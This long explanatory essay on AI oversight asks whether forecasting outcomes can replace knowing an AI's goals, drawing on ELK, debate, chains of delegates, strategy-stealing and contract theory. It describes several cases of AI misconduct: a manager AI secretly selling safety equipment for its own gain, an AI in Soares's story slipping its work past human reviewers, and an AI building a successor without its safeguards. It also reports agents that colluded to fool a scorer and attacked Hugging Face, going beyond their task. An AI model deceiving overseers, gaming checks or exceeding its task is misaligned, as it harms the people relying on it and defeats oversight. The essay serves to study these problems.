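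The practical evidence is thinner. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which debate helped some limited language models judge other models more accurately. But according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most positive findings come from tests in which the judge isn't allowed to see reference material, so debate can help simply by passing on information the judge could otherwise have looked up. The same paper points out that a liar can win by being more convincing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. The closest example Li and colleagues mention is large-scale training in mathematics, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

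Yudkowsky expects debate to fail once AIs are smart enough to cooperate against the judge. MIRI cites his example of an AI that checks another AI's designs and lets a dangerous one through in exchange for half the universe. Christiano replies that developers don't have to rely on what the AIs want, because training can select for AIs that raise compelling objections to each other's proposals. The owner would still have to trust that an AI trained to object will do so when it matters, just as she had to trust the reporter to stay honest on nights nobody had labelled.

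If debate works, the substitution argument can still hold for a plan with far more effects than the owner could ask about. But she must still be able to judge the smallest claims in the debate. Debate won't settle whether lower costs justify the loss of 40 jobs, or give her the concepts she needs to judge an alien form of life.

### The effects lie far in the future

An overseer can sometimes evaluate effects that are decades away. Suppose a plan buries waste solvent in steel drums that will rust through in 60 years and poison the town's water. The owner understands that outcome, so she can reject the plan today if the predictor can forecast it.

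Many distant effects are harder to foresee, so an honest predictor will give only a small probability of harm. Because small risks add up across plans, the owner would need to limit the total risk to the town's water as well as the risk from each plan.

The problem is more serious if the overseer can't judge the distant effects even when she knows what they are. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that many bad actions have no recognisable consequences for many years. By then, the world may be too complicated for people alive today to say whether those consequences are good or bad. He thinks competition will push the world towards a bad outcome unless we build an AI that understands our preferences about such slow harms.

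Debate can help with the drums, because the owner can check today how fast steel rusts in wet soil. It can't help much with the question of whether a society 60 years from now, with institutions nobody has yet imagined, is a good one. A true description of that society wouldn't tell her whether to approve the plan. She would need to know what people who understood the society would think of it, and whether to trust their judgement.

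## Can the hard judgements be left to people in the future?

The owner can't judge a society 60 years from now, but the people who live in it may be able to. Christiano and colleagues propose that she rely on their judgement. This is a form of indirect normativity, which means defining a good outcome as whatever suitably chosen people in the future would judge to be good, instead of trying to define it today. The owner doesn't have to wait for those people to exist, because the AI predicts what they would say and uses the prediction to choose a plan tonight.

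Someone evaluating an AI's plan can't trust just any future people to judge it, because a plan that drugged or deceived everyone might also win their approval. Christiano and colleagues therefore have her choose only the first judge, using a standard she can already apply, and let each judge choose the next.

### A chain of delegates

The procedure has five steps:

1. The AI considers many possible futures, each resulting from different actions it could take. Most of them contain people the owner could trust to decide for her, such as later versions of herself.
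2. She compares what happens to these people over the next 24 hours and picks the one she would most like to hand over to. Call this person H₁. (These labels have nothing to do with the H that stood for harm in her rule.)
3. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick from the same set of futures. That person is H₂.
4. The AI predicts whom H₂ would pick, and so on through a long series of delegates.
5. The AI chooses the plan that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

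Suppose the AI has two plans for the factory's waste solvent. One releases an engineered microbe that eats the solvent but will evolve, over decades, into forms of life that nobody today could classify. The other keeps the waste in lined storage above ground. The owner can't tell which is better, because she doesn't know whether the new life would matter morally.

She starts with two possible versions of tomorrow. In one, she works all night and misses dinner. In the other, she eats, sleeps and spends the morning with a soil biologist. She would rather leave the judgement to the second version of herself, so she calls that version H₁. She can ask the reporter whether H₁ is really her, and whether anyone has threatened or hurt H₁. These are narrow questions that a reporter should be able to answer, and they don't require her to know anything about microbes.

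H₁ has learned enough from the biologist to know that she needs more time. The AI predicts that she would hand over to H₂, who is herself a day later, after she has visited the farms downstream. H₂ realises that she will never master the subject, so she picks H₃, the biologist in a future where he has time to run a proper trial. Thousands of choices later, the delegates are people who have studied such creatures all their lives and have concepts the owner lacks. If the AI predicts that the last of them would say the creatures suffer and nobody should have made them, it chooses the store.

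By default, people would leave the hard judgements to themselves in the near future, because they trust someone so similar. They could choose someone else if they were about to die or thought another person was wiser. Christiano and colleagues also suggest having two AIs debate whom to choose. Each debater would support its predictions with the reporter's answers.

They use a strawberry to explain why it helps to trace something back through small steps. If an AI assembles something from atoms and puts it on a plate, it may be unclear whether it counts as a strawberry. It is much clearer whether somebody picked it from a plant, whether that plant grew from another plant's seed, and so on back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual. Similarly, the owner may be unable to recognise a wise judge 60 years from now, but she and her delegates can check how that judge came about,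 one day at a time.

Christiano and colleagues call the proposal rough and say it may not even be desirable as it stands. They mainly want to show why answers to narrow questions might be enough. One complication is that the future is uncertain, so the owner would be choosing a probability distribution over delegates, and the next choice would have to combine the preferences of many possible people. Another is that a delegate might find that the AI can't get her any food that night and wish it had acted differently last week. The AI should take that complaint into account today, but this makes the procedure considerably more complicated. They hoped to return to the proposal in much more detail.

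### What the chain takes for granted

The proposal rests on four assumptions:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People are content for AI systems to look after the basics, by today's moral standards, and otherwise mostly wait until people have worked out what they want.
- The AI can reason about what people want, and what they will say later, at least as well as the ELK report does.
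- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of that difficulty too.

Even reasonable people make mistakes, and a chain of one-day steps lasting 60 years has about 21,900 links. If each link had a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong in a way that no later delegate corrected, the chain would have about a 20% chance of failing.

Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already run it. Everyone makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow, and trusts that future self to choose well in turn. The researchers compare this to a bucket brigade, in which each person passes the bucket to the next. They see little hope of anyone else working out what to do if future people can't, even with all the tools built by then.

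The comparison with ordinary life is limited because an AI that considers thousands of possible futures gives the owner far more versions of herself to choose from. The one she likes best may be unusually likely to choose badly, for the same reason that the plan with the biggest predicted savings may have dangers the predictor missed. Christiano and colleagues briefly suggest handing the judgements to a distribution of people instead of a single favourite when this is a concern.

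The delegates could also drift a long way without any of them making an obvious mistake. Paul Christiano discusses this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), using the example of a sixteenth-century nobleman. If the nobleman has very specific wishes for the future, he has no clear way to make later generations respect them. If he thinks later generations will be wiser and should get what they want, he only has to wait and make sure nobody does anything rash. Christiano mostly sympathises with the second attitude, because his own values came from many generations each giving way to the next. He is more worried about changes unlike any in the past, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want.

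### Gathering influence before knowing what it is for

Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to predict in any detail the opinions of someone 21,900 choices away. But whatever people want by then, they will almost certainly be unhappy if they have lost all power over their future. So the AI can keep people safe and gather money, technology and other things useful for many purposes, which the researchers call flexible influence. People can decide later how to use it.

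In the solvent example, this favours storing the waste even if the AI has no idea what anyone will think of the microbes, because people can still treat stored waste however they like but can't recover the microbes once they are released.

If no AI can influence the distant future, the owner loses nothing by having one that can't. She needs an AI that looks that far ahead only to keep up with a rival AI that does. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means using one that would have been available to the other player.

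Suppose a rival AI wants to turn the valley into paperclips and begins by buying power stations. The owner's AI can buy power stations in the same way and hold them for her until she knows what she wants.

If this works in general, people who start with most of the world's resources should keep most of them. Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that the people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, each of the 100 parties should end up with 1% of the influence on average, leaving people with 99%.

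Lukas Finnveden noted in a comment on the post that Taylor's argument works only if the total is fixed, so that one party can gain only what others lose. In the real world, a rival could threaten to destroy things and demand more than its share. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, agreed that people who had aligned their AIs, held 99% of the resources and didn't fight among themselves would probably keep them. He was less sure how they would get into that position, since he mostly worried about futures where people fail to align AI and deploy it anyway.

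Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers unaligned AI the most important. If every clever AI wants paperclips, building one helps only people who want paperclips. ARC's proposal tries to deal with this by getting honest predictions from an AI that is as clever as the rival.

People's fragility is a separate problem. A rival that needs no food or clean air can threaten to release a plague, while the owner's AI has to keep her alive, both for her own sake and to find out what she wants. Machines are vulnerable too because they depend on complicated infrastructure, but the two sides may not be equally vulnerable. A rival whose only goal is growth may have a further advantage, because it can burn the valley's forests to expand a little faster, while the owner's AI can't do the same without destroying something she may want to keep.

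In a poll for the forum's review of its 2019 posts, 23 people estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to true that we can basically act as if it is. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. They were volunteers on a discussion forum, so the poll shows little except that people who had thought about the question disagreed widely.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai argued that an AI built on Christiano's plan would respect its user's mistakes along with her short-term wishes, so it might lose to a rival that plans directly for a distant goal.

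Christiano replied that he meant wishes more like "make me money and make sure I stay in control of the company" than "start a car company". Better still would be "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai asked what would happen if the user didn't realise that some resource was valuable. Christiano answered that if she expects what her rivals are gathering to be more useful than what her own AI is gathering, then in her view her AI would do better by copying them.

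Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. A player can see that the opponent is getting better positions but have no idea what to do about it. Her only remedy is to let an AI that tries directly to win make every decision, whatever she thinks of its moves. Christiano had already said he probably wouldn't have time to continue the discussion much further.

ARC's chain of delegates, published two years later, offers a partial answer. The player can't judge the twelfth move, but at the end of the game she will know who won, so her AI can choose the move by predicting the verdict she will give then. However, this is close to what Dai said she would be forced to do, because the AI is planning directly for a distant result and she accepts moves she can't assess because she trusts its prediction.

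Dai also questioned whether people can wait, since some highly consequential decisions might have to come early, before the competing AIs have done much thinking. If so, people could win the race for resources and still lose much of what they might have had, and ARC's second assumption would fail. Finnveden replied that only some kinds of thinking should matter here. Working out a better way to cool computers, for example, should not harm later bargaining with distant civilisations.

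Dai also objected that the best strategy for gaining resources might involve creating large numbers of suffering minds. A rival might even do this on purpose so that decent people couldn't copy its strategy. Christiano said he wasn't sure this was possible.

### An advertisement that works five years later

A rival could also leave the owner alive but change what she wants. This is the main threat to the chain, because she might approve of every link.

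Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible and designs a ten-second advertisement. A viewer feels no different after watching it, but five years later he decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends his time making them. If the AI judges outcomes by what the viewer believes after all his reflection, it will conclude that the advertisement led to an excellent future and that it should help.

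If the factory owner saw this advertisement, she would still eat, sleep and stay healthy every day for five years. Each delegate would look back on the previous one and find nothing wrong. An honest reporter might not help either, because the owner has no idea how ten seconds of film could affect her views years later, and a narrow reporter treats whatever she can't model as chance. A virus that gradually changed her values with hardly any symptoms would present the same problem.

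Christiano and colleagues rely on the manipulation being rare unless somebody chooses their actions very carefully to bring it about, so the AI doesn't have to detect it. Before the owner watches any advertisements, she has no strong preference among the many she might see. The AI can therefore compare all the versions of her that come from futures she considers equally good.

Suppose there are 1,000 such futures, each with a different advertisement. Five years later, 999 versions of her would rate a valley full of paperclips at −100, and the one who saw the marketer's advertisement would rate it at +100. If the marketer's future is the one that actually happens and the AI uses only her verdict there, it will score the paperclips at +100. If it averages all 1,000 verdicts, it will score them at −99.8. She doesn't have to know that there was any manipulation or how it worked.

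However, the AI has to vary the right things. If it varies only its own choices, such as whether to lock the factory door, the marketer's advertisement may appear in all 1,000 futures, and every version of her will love paperclips. It must also vary what the marketer shows her. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI as sophisticated as the marketer could do this. If the AI can reason about the marketer only in general terms, they hope the same reasoning would help it estimate what would have happened otherwise. They call this plausible but far from certain. They also think it fairly plausible that questions about how things could have gone would remain an open problem even with a full solution to narrow ELK.

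### When the unusual future is the right one

Christiano and colleagues also give a case in which averaging produces the wrong answer. People are adapted to a certain kind of air and pressure. Suppose a slight change in the air does them no immediate harm but slowly makes them lose their judgement. By the time the effects are serious, life may have changed so much that an observer from today can't tell that anything is wrong.

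Suppose the AI considers 1,000 possible atmospheres, and people keep their judgement in only ten of them. The ten sane verdicts would then look unusual. The AI would average all 1,000 verdicts, 990 of them from people who have lost their judgement, and conclude that healthy reflection leads to that average. Comparing the verdicts doesn't show whether an unusual one comes from manipulation or from conditions that people need in order to think.

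ARC suggests fixing this by treating the average as a default that the AI can set aside for a good reason. One good reason is that a particular future is closer than the others to the conditions people have historically lived in. The AI would then prefer ordinary air even though it is rare among the possibilities. It wouldn't need to know why other air drives people mad. It could keep people away from some changes or agree with other AIs to introduce changes slowly.

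Christiano and colleagues warn against favouring the future that would have happened if nobody had asked, because it might include the marketer's advertisement. They see the slow effects of new environments as a general problem of rapid technological change rather than of alignment itself.

The repair works better for air than for ideas. Suppose that in one of 1,000 equally promising evenings, the owner meets a teacher who convinces her, with good reasons, that the creatures in the soil can suffer, and that in the other 999 she never thinks of it. Averaging would discard this insight along with the advertisement, and the evening with the teacher is no closer to historical conditions than the others. She can keep the insight only if she, or an early delegate, can tell in advance that an evening with the teacher is better.

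### Judges from another future

The owner's own AI may also have a reason to manipulate the people it serves. It is supposed to gather influence for them, and it judges a plan by predicting how pleased they will be. Earning money in a competitive economy may be much harder than making them easy to please.

Suppose an honest plan would build up a large fund for the town over ten years, and the townspeople would rate the result 7 out of 10. A manipulative plan would build up almost nothing but leave them delighted, so they would rate it 10. If the people in each future rate their own lives, the AI will choose the manipulative plan.

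Christiano and colleagues therefore separate the person who judges a future from the people who live in it. Someone from a third future, whom neither plan has affected, would ask today's AI what happens under each plan. She might rate the honest plan 7 and the manipulative plan 2. Making the townspeople easier to please wouldn't change her rating, because she is rating what happened to them. Christiano and colleagues describe this as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which they credit to Everitt (2018).

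The judge's preferences may differ from those of the people she is judging. She might give a low mark to a future whose inhabitants had chosen a quiet life for good reasons. Christiano and colleagues mention this difficulty but think the basic idea can probably still work.

### What the owner now has to trust

The owner can still use her original rule if she also counts "an outcome that the last delegate would reject" as harm. She still hasn't read the AI's goals, so the substitution argument keeps its form, and it now covers effects she can't judge herself.

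But the AI must now predict much more than how fans and vapour affect the air in the paint shop. It must also predict what people would say after years of learning, in futures that depend on its own later actions. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether it is reasonable to ask an AI such questions. They are hopeful because any AI planning far ahead must already consider something like them, at least implicitly. They expect good results if the AI is as smart as its unaligned rivals, understands people to some minimum standard and answers honestly about the futures it predicts.

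They also want to use the last delegate's opinion to choose the best plan, which is more demanding than using it only to veto plans. Turner's objection to planners that seek a high score applies here too, because a mistake in any of 21,900 predicted choices could make a plan score well.

She could test the first few links. If the AI predicts what she will say tomorrow about tonight's plan, she can compare the prediction with what she actually says. She would have to wait decades to test its predictions about later delegates, and she could never test what people would have said in the futures it decided against.

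## What if the danger lies in decisions the AI has yet to make?

The owner's rule assumes that a plan specifies what the AI will do, but many useful plans only give an AI money, access or time and let it decide later how to use them. Such a plan may harm nobody as written. Its outcome depends on later adaptation, the choices the AI makes in response to what it finds after the owner has approved the plan.

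### A year of signing authority

Suppose the AI manager asks for authority to sign contracts in the factory's name for a year. The request is reasonable, since prices change by the hour and the factory loses good deals while the manager waits for the owner to approve them. The owner asks her predictor how likely serious harm, such as injured painters or bankruptcy, is to follow within the year.

If the manager is loyal, the probability of serious harm is 0.1%, from ordinary bad luck. If it is disloyal, the probability is 60%. The predictor can't tell which it is and gives disloyalty a probability of 5%, so it reports:

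P(H | *a*) = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.6 ≈ 0.031

The owner's limit is 1%, so she refuses. She never asked what the manager wants, but her predictor had to form a belief about it. About 97% of the reported risk comes from the possibility that the manager is disloyal. A loyal manager carries a risk of 0.1% and a disloyal one 60%, so the predictor's 3.1% is an average over the manager's possible goals, not the risk from any actual manager.

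The proof that the owner's limit holds for any goal assumed that a plan was equally risky whoever proposed it. With signing authority, the risk of the plan itself depends on the goal G, and the predictor reports an average:

P(H | *a*) = Σ P(G) × P(H | *a*, G)

The owner's rule limits this average, but not the risk under each goal.

| Predictor's probability that the manager is disloyal | Reported risk | Owner's decision | Risk if the manager really is disloyal |
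|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | Reject | 60% |
| 1% | 0.7% | Approve | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | Approve | 60% |

She approves whenever the predictor's probability of disloyalty is below about 1.5%. If the manager is disloyal, it will cause serious harm 60 times as often as her limit allows. According to the substitution argument, no goal could make an approved manager exceed that limit.

The rule still works on average if the predictor's beliefs about managers are well calibrated. Suppose 1,000 owners each have a manager with a 1% chance of disloyalty, and all the owners approve. About ten managers are disloyal, and six of those cause serious harm. One loyal manager also causes serious harm, through bad luck. That makes seven disasters, fewer than the ten the owners were prepared to accept.

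But the 1% chance of disloyalty is hard to check. The owner can test her gauge to find out how often it fails, whereas a disloyal manager may behave exactly like a loyal one until it has something to gain. And if all 1,000 factories run copies of the same AI, the managers are probably all loyal or all disloyal. There is then a 99% chance of about one disaster and a 1% chance of about 600. The average is still seven, but an owner who accepted a small risk for her own factory has not agreed to a 1% chance of about 600 disasters.

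The forecast does save the owner some work. If the predictor could recognise a disloyal manager, it would report 60%, and she could refuse without working out the manager's goal herself. But the predictor would still need an accurate belief about that goal.

### What a contract leaves out

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts between people. A contract is incomplete if it leaves open what should happen in some situations. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart distinguish the specific rights a contract lists from the residual rights, which cover everything else. Listing every right may cost too much, so somebody has to hold the residual rights. Grossman and Hart define owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it.

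They apply this to insurance. An insurer and a sales agent can agree in advance on a commission but not on every later decision about the customers, so it matters which of them owns the customer list. An agent who owns it has more reason to look for customers who will stay for years, because the insurer can't take those customers away later.

In their model, the two sides can bargain again after they learn what has happened. Ownership matters because it determines what each would have if the bargaining failed, and therefore how much each is willing to invest beforehand. The factory owner may not get a chance to bargain, because if the manager signs a ruinous contract in March, the owner may not hear about it until April. Signing authority gives the manager the residual rights over the factory's purchases, so its goals matter even more than in the insurance example.

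Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied these ideas to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare the reward that designers give an AI to an incomplete contract. Suppose designers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room and don't mention a vase in its path. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down, but the robot has only the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think researchers should try to build AI systems that can fill such gaps as people do.

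A manager of that kind would treat "don't poison the painters" as part of any authority the owner gave it. But to rely on this, the owner would need to know that the manager would infer the right limits in situations she hadn't thought of, which again requires knowing something about its goals.

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole question whether these gaps have to matter. They point out that people who can't describe a future situation may still be able to forecast what it will be worth to them. A company that pays for research can't describe an invention nobody has made, but it may be able to estimate the chance that the invention will earn 10 million. Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, the parties to a contract can do as well as if they could describe everything in advance. The parties write the contract in terms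 of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them. Each side reports what has happened, and the contract sets the consequences so that honest reporting is in both sides' interests.

This result resembles the substitution argument. The owner can't list the contracts her manager might sign, but perhaps she doesn't need to if she can forecast how they will turn out for her.

The conditions are demanding, however. Both sides must know how likely each combination of their payoffs is, find out which situation has arisen, and reason correctly about the consequences of their reports. Someone must enforce the contract, and the result is simplest if the two sides can commit not to renegotiate. The manager might break several of these conditions by hiding what happened or by not caring about any penalty a court could impose.

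The condition about payoffs is the most important here. A company can forecast its profit from a joint project only if it has some idea of what its partner will do, and that depends on what the partner stands to gain. Maskin and Tirole remove the need to describe every situation in advance, but their contracting parties already know a good deal about each other's preferences. The owner has to get this knowledge from her predictor, and how much she can learn from it depends on how much the manager has already decided.

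### Asking an AI that already intends the harm

Suppose the manager already intends to sell the paint shop's extraction system in March and spend the money on more computers for itself. It has left this out of its request, but it has worked out the sale, so an honest reporter with access to its computation can say that the paint shop will have no extraction system by December. The owner can find this out by asking about the equipment, without asking about loyalty or intentions, because the manager's intention affects the answer like any other cause.

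The substitution argument works well here if the reporter can find the intention. Christiano and colleagues discuss AI systems that build an internal model of the world and use it to search for plans. They had "very little idea" how hard it would be to elicit latent knowledge from such a system. They thought it might be straightforward once researchers had learned to translate an AI's concepts into human ones, or that most of the difficulty might still remain.

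One of their worries applies especially to an unusual request like the manager's. A powerful system that reasons about how to score well will probably know which questions could have come up in training, and it might answer those honestly and others badly. If training never included a manager with a year's control of a real factory, the system may recognise that the owner's question is new.

### Harm that the AI has not thought of yet

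Now suppose the manager intends no harm. Each week, there is a 1% chance that a supplier will offer it a cheap solvent whose poisonous fumes don't register on the gauge. The manager has never considered such an offer but would accept one. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%.

If the owner asks in January whether the manager intends to poison anyone, the honest answer is no. A defender of ELK argued about the stolen diamond that an AI can't exploit something it doesn't know, but that ignorance protects the painters only until the offer arrives. Even a solution to ELK wouldn't make the AI work out in January how it will respond in March.

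*Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) describes an AI that comes to deceive people, although nobody could have found a deceptive intention in it beforehand. Its developers have trained it to shut down any line of thought that leads towards deception. The AI is designing a synthetic organism and sends lists of experiments to a laboratory run by people. While checking an unusually long list for problems, it notices that longer lists have led to longer delays. From this it estimates a more than 1% chance that this list will tie up the laboratory for 200 years.

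The delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions. The AI can't think about the review, because its training blocks thoughts that lead towards evading it. But it can treat the delay as a technical obstacle. When its reasoning keeps stalling, it uses a method that has worked on other problems: it restates the situation as an abstract network with a goal and searches for a route. The reviewers are now points in the network, so the block on deceptive thoughts doesn't apply, and the search finds a way to get the list past them.

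None of these steps looks deceptive on its own, and the developers want the AI to have all the methods it used. An AI that couldn't look at a problem from another angle would be much less useful. Soares attributes the deception to a fact about the world rather than to any particular thought. Deceiving the reviewers would help this AI get what it wants, and its developers have built it to be good at finding and using helpful facts.

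He sees two ways to prevent this. Developers could build an AI with aims that deception wouldn't serve. It could then freely consider whether to deceive people and conclude that it shouldn't. Or they could make sure it never combines its methods in a way that reveals the advantage of deception, which would require a very good understanding of how it thinks. The first requires getting the AI's goals right, and the second requires far more than a forecast of what will happen in the laboratory.

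A separate predictor might still catch the problem. Nobody has trained it to avoid thinking about the reviewers, so it could recognise what the delays are and foresee that the AI will look for a way around them. To do so, it would need to know that the AI treats a delay as something to overcome and which methods the AI is likely to try.

Soares discussed a draft with ARC's Mark Xu, who thought the story was about an AI failing to understand the consequences of its own actions, a problem ARC already had in mind. If Xu is right, better forecasts might be enough. Soares disagreed. He thought the AI could understand its own workings and still not care about reporting them, and that shallow training in honest reporting might fail as the AI became more capable.

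Xu also said that most people who want honest AI would train it to report what is happening inside it, instead of just penalising deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who thought penalising deception might well work. He had not meant his post to criticise approaches like ELK, and he thought a worst-case solution to ELK would teach researchers something about the problem. Xu was puzzled that the AI would resort to an abstract network when there should be far more mundane ways to get around the block. Soares thought this was a fair question but didn't settle it.

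The story is invented, and Soares calls it unlikely and too specific. A reader who later reviewed the post said it had strongly influenced him, but he still wanted somebody to develop the idea with less reliance on stories.

A reply called *Thoughts on solving deep deception* gives an example with much simpler agents. Organisms under pressure to replicate misled the man overseeing them, without any thought of deceiving him. He eventually succeeded by watching for the result he didn't want and stopping it as it began. This partly supports the substitution argument, since he dealt with the deception by attending to its consequences, and there was no deceptive thought to find. But he was watching events as they happened, whereas the owner has to decide about the whole year in January.

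Real AI agents have also turned to harmful conduct partway through an assigned task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe one such incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they investigated for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents computer-security problems to solve, some of which were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began working together to fool the automatic scorer. Three days later, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that this was outside their task and joined anyway, while the forum version of the *Brief independent investigation* describes one that judged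 it malicious and refused. An overseer who had approved the task as written would have seen nothing in it about Hugging Face. The agents made the harmful choices after they had run into an obstacle and made contact with each other. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read the enormous record. Their findings also don't show whether anyone could have predicted the attack from what was happening inside the agents when they started.

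### Questions about what the AI would do

Even if the manager has no harmful intention in January, the owner can still ask what it would do if a supplier offered the poisonous solvent. If it answered honestly, it would say that it would buy the solvent, and she would refuse to give it signing authority.

She could ask the same kind of question about a bribe, a fire, a strike or a chance to copy itself to another company's computers. Each answer would tell her how the manager would choose in a situation it hasn't met. Enough answers would tell her a great deal about its goals, because an AI's goals direct its choices across such situations. By collecting these predictions, she would be reading the goals one situation at a time.

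It may also be hard to get good answers. Christiano and colleagues say that questions about how things could have gone are relatively easy when an AI chooses by imagining several actions and predicting what follows from each. They say such questions become much harder when they concern other agents weighing their own options, including future copies of the AI. The manager in March, with its new authority and a supplier's offer to consider, is such a copy.

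Suppose the owner asks what will happen if the manager buys a cheap solvent in March. By the predictor's estimate, the manager is almost certainly loyal and would buy the solvent only after tests had shown it was safe. So in nearly all the futures where the purchase happens, the solvent is harmless, and the predictor forecasts clean air. But the owner wanted to know what would happen if the manager bought the solvent without those tests. To answer that, the predictor has to model a choice to which it gives a low probability, and select what else about the world to change. It could model a careless manager, a misleading test or a different aim, and each would lead to a different forecast.

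As with the chain of delegates, Christiano and colleagues find some hope in the reasoning an unaligned AI would have to do anyway. If it gathers resources for future copies of itself, it must consider how those copies will use them to gather more for later copies. An equally capable AI working for people may be able to reason in the same way.

However, if the unaligned AI expects its copies to share its goal, it can predict that they will use the resources to pursue that goal, even if it doesn't know exactly how. An overseer who wants to know where those resources will end up also needs to know that goal.

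### A successor that nobody can predict

The manager could build another AI to make the later decisions for it. The researchers who imagined the simulated camera feed also considered plans in which the SmartVault's AI builds a child AI that is strictly smarter than its predictor. The predictor can't work out what the child AI will do, but it may still be able to predict that the camera will keep showing the diamond on its pedestal. They compare this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, when you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict his next move.

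As with the simulated feed, the predictor can forecast the camera's footage perfectly without keeping track of the real diamond. It may also stop tracking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, because the footage will be the same either way. An honest reporter could then answer that the diamond is safe and that nobody has touched the sensors. To detect the danger, the owners would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors. One reader asked how the child AI came to be built and why its maker hadn't applied the same safety methods to it. A careful maker would have applied them, but whether a maker is careful in this way depends on what it wants.

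In an extreme version of Soares's own example, an AI that can't solve a problem might write another AI to solve it and leave out the parts of itself that block deceptive thoughts. Leaving them out isn't a deceptive act, so a detector that looks for thoughts about misleading people might not flag it.

The chess comparison is an example of what *Vingean uncertainty* describes, in which we become less sure what an agent smarter than us will do but more sure of the result. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

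The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't predict every move it would make, but they knew it would try to win. If they could have predicted every move, they could have played chess as well as it did by making those moves themselves.

*Vingean uncertainty* contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary chess machine named RandomBlue. Suppose there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random with exactly those chances. On every turn, your predictions for the next move are the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought was terrible is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you have probably missed something.

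So a forecast of the result can contain information that isn't in your forecasts of the separate moves. This helps the owner in one respect, because she wants to know about results and doesn't need to know which contracts a successor will sign. But an agent's skill makes the result predictable only to someone who knows its goal, as you know Deep Blue's. If a third machine searched just as skilfully for ways to lose, you would be no better at predicting its moves, and you would expect the opposite result.

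Some predictions don't require knowledge of a final goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer might recognise that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. The owner could likewise expect almost any capable successor to try to acquire money and computers, because these are useful for many purposes. That prediction might be enough to make her refuse a plan. But if she wanted the successor to have money to run the factory, she would need to know what else it might do with the money.

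The unpredictability can also disappear in a very simple, closed domain where people already know the best strategy. If the successor could only choose between two approved suppliers, the predictor could consider both choices and the owner could ask about each. Leaving that choice to the successor would be safe because the plan left so little undecided, but it would also be worth much less to the owner.

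Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the idea to agents that build or modify other agents. The builder must decide whether to approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. A reader asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. In principle they could, because they would be running the program by hand. The owner would then be running the successor before deciding whether it was safe to run, and she would also have to supply everything it would observe during the year.

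Researchers have looked for ways to justify trust in a successor without such a simulation. Deep Blue's programmers could do this informally, because they understood how it searched and could conclude that it would search effectively for a win. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares about how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions. Formal work has concentrated on the theory of tiling agents, which approve successors based on general properties of their designs instead of their exact actions. *Vingean uncertainty* describes this work as only slowly getting started.

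A successor could appear inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that trains a smaller model to simulate certain objects more quickly. The smaller model may have latent knowledge of its own, so the reporter would need a second reporter to read it. The first reporter might train the second to say what a human would believe. The people who built the system had to work hard to avoid this mistake, and nothing guarantees that the AI will avoid it too.

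As possible remedies, they suggest that people could find the smaller model and apply ELK to it themselves, or that the AI could provide evidence that its answer came from an honest method. A good solution to ELK might also carry over to the smaller model unchanged, although they don't find this especially plausible.

Christiano and colleagues also mention an AI that designs a completely new kind of AI. They leave that problem to future people and AI systems, and for now ask only whether today's AI would be adequately motivated to make its creation safe. They think it would be if people had obtained its knowledge in a form they could use themselves, but they are much less sure it would be under their other approaches. An owner who lets her manager build such a successor is therefore relying on the manager's motives, even if every prediction she has received is true.

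## Do repeated checks and self-forecasts solve the problem of later decisions?

The owner's trouble with signing authority came from approving a whole year of decisions in January. She could instead keep the authority herself and judge each contract when the manager proposes it. By then the supplier has made its offer, and the predictor only has to forecast the consequences of one purchase.

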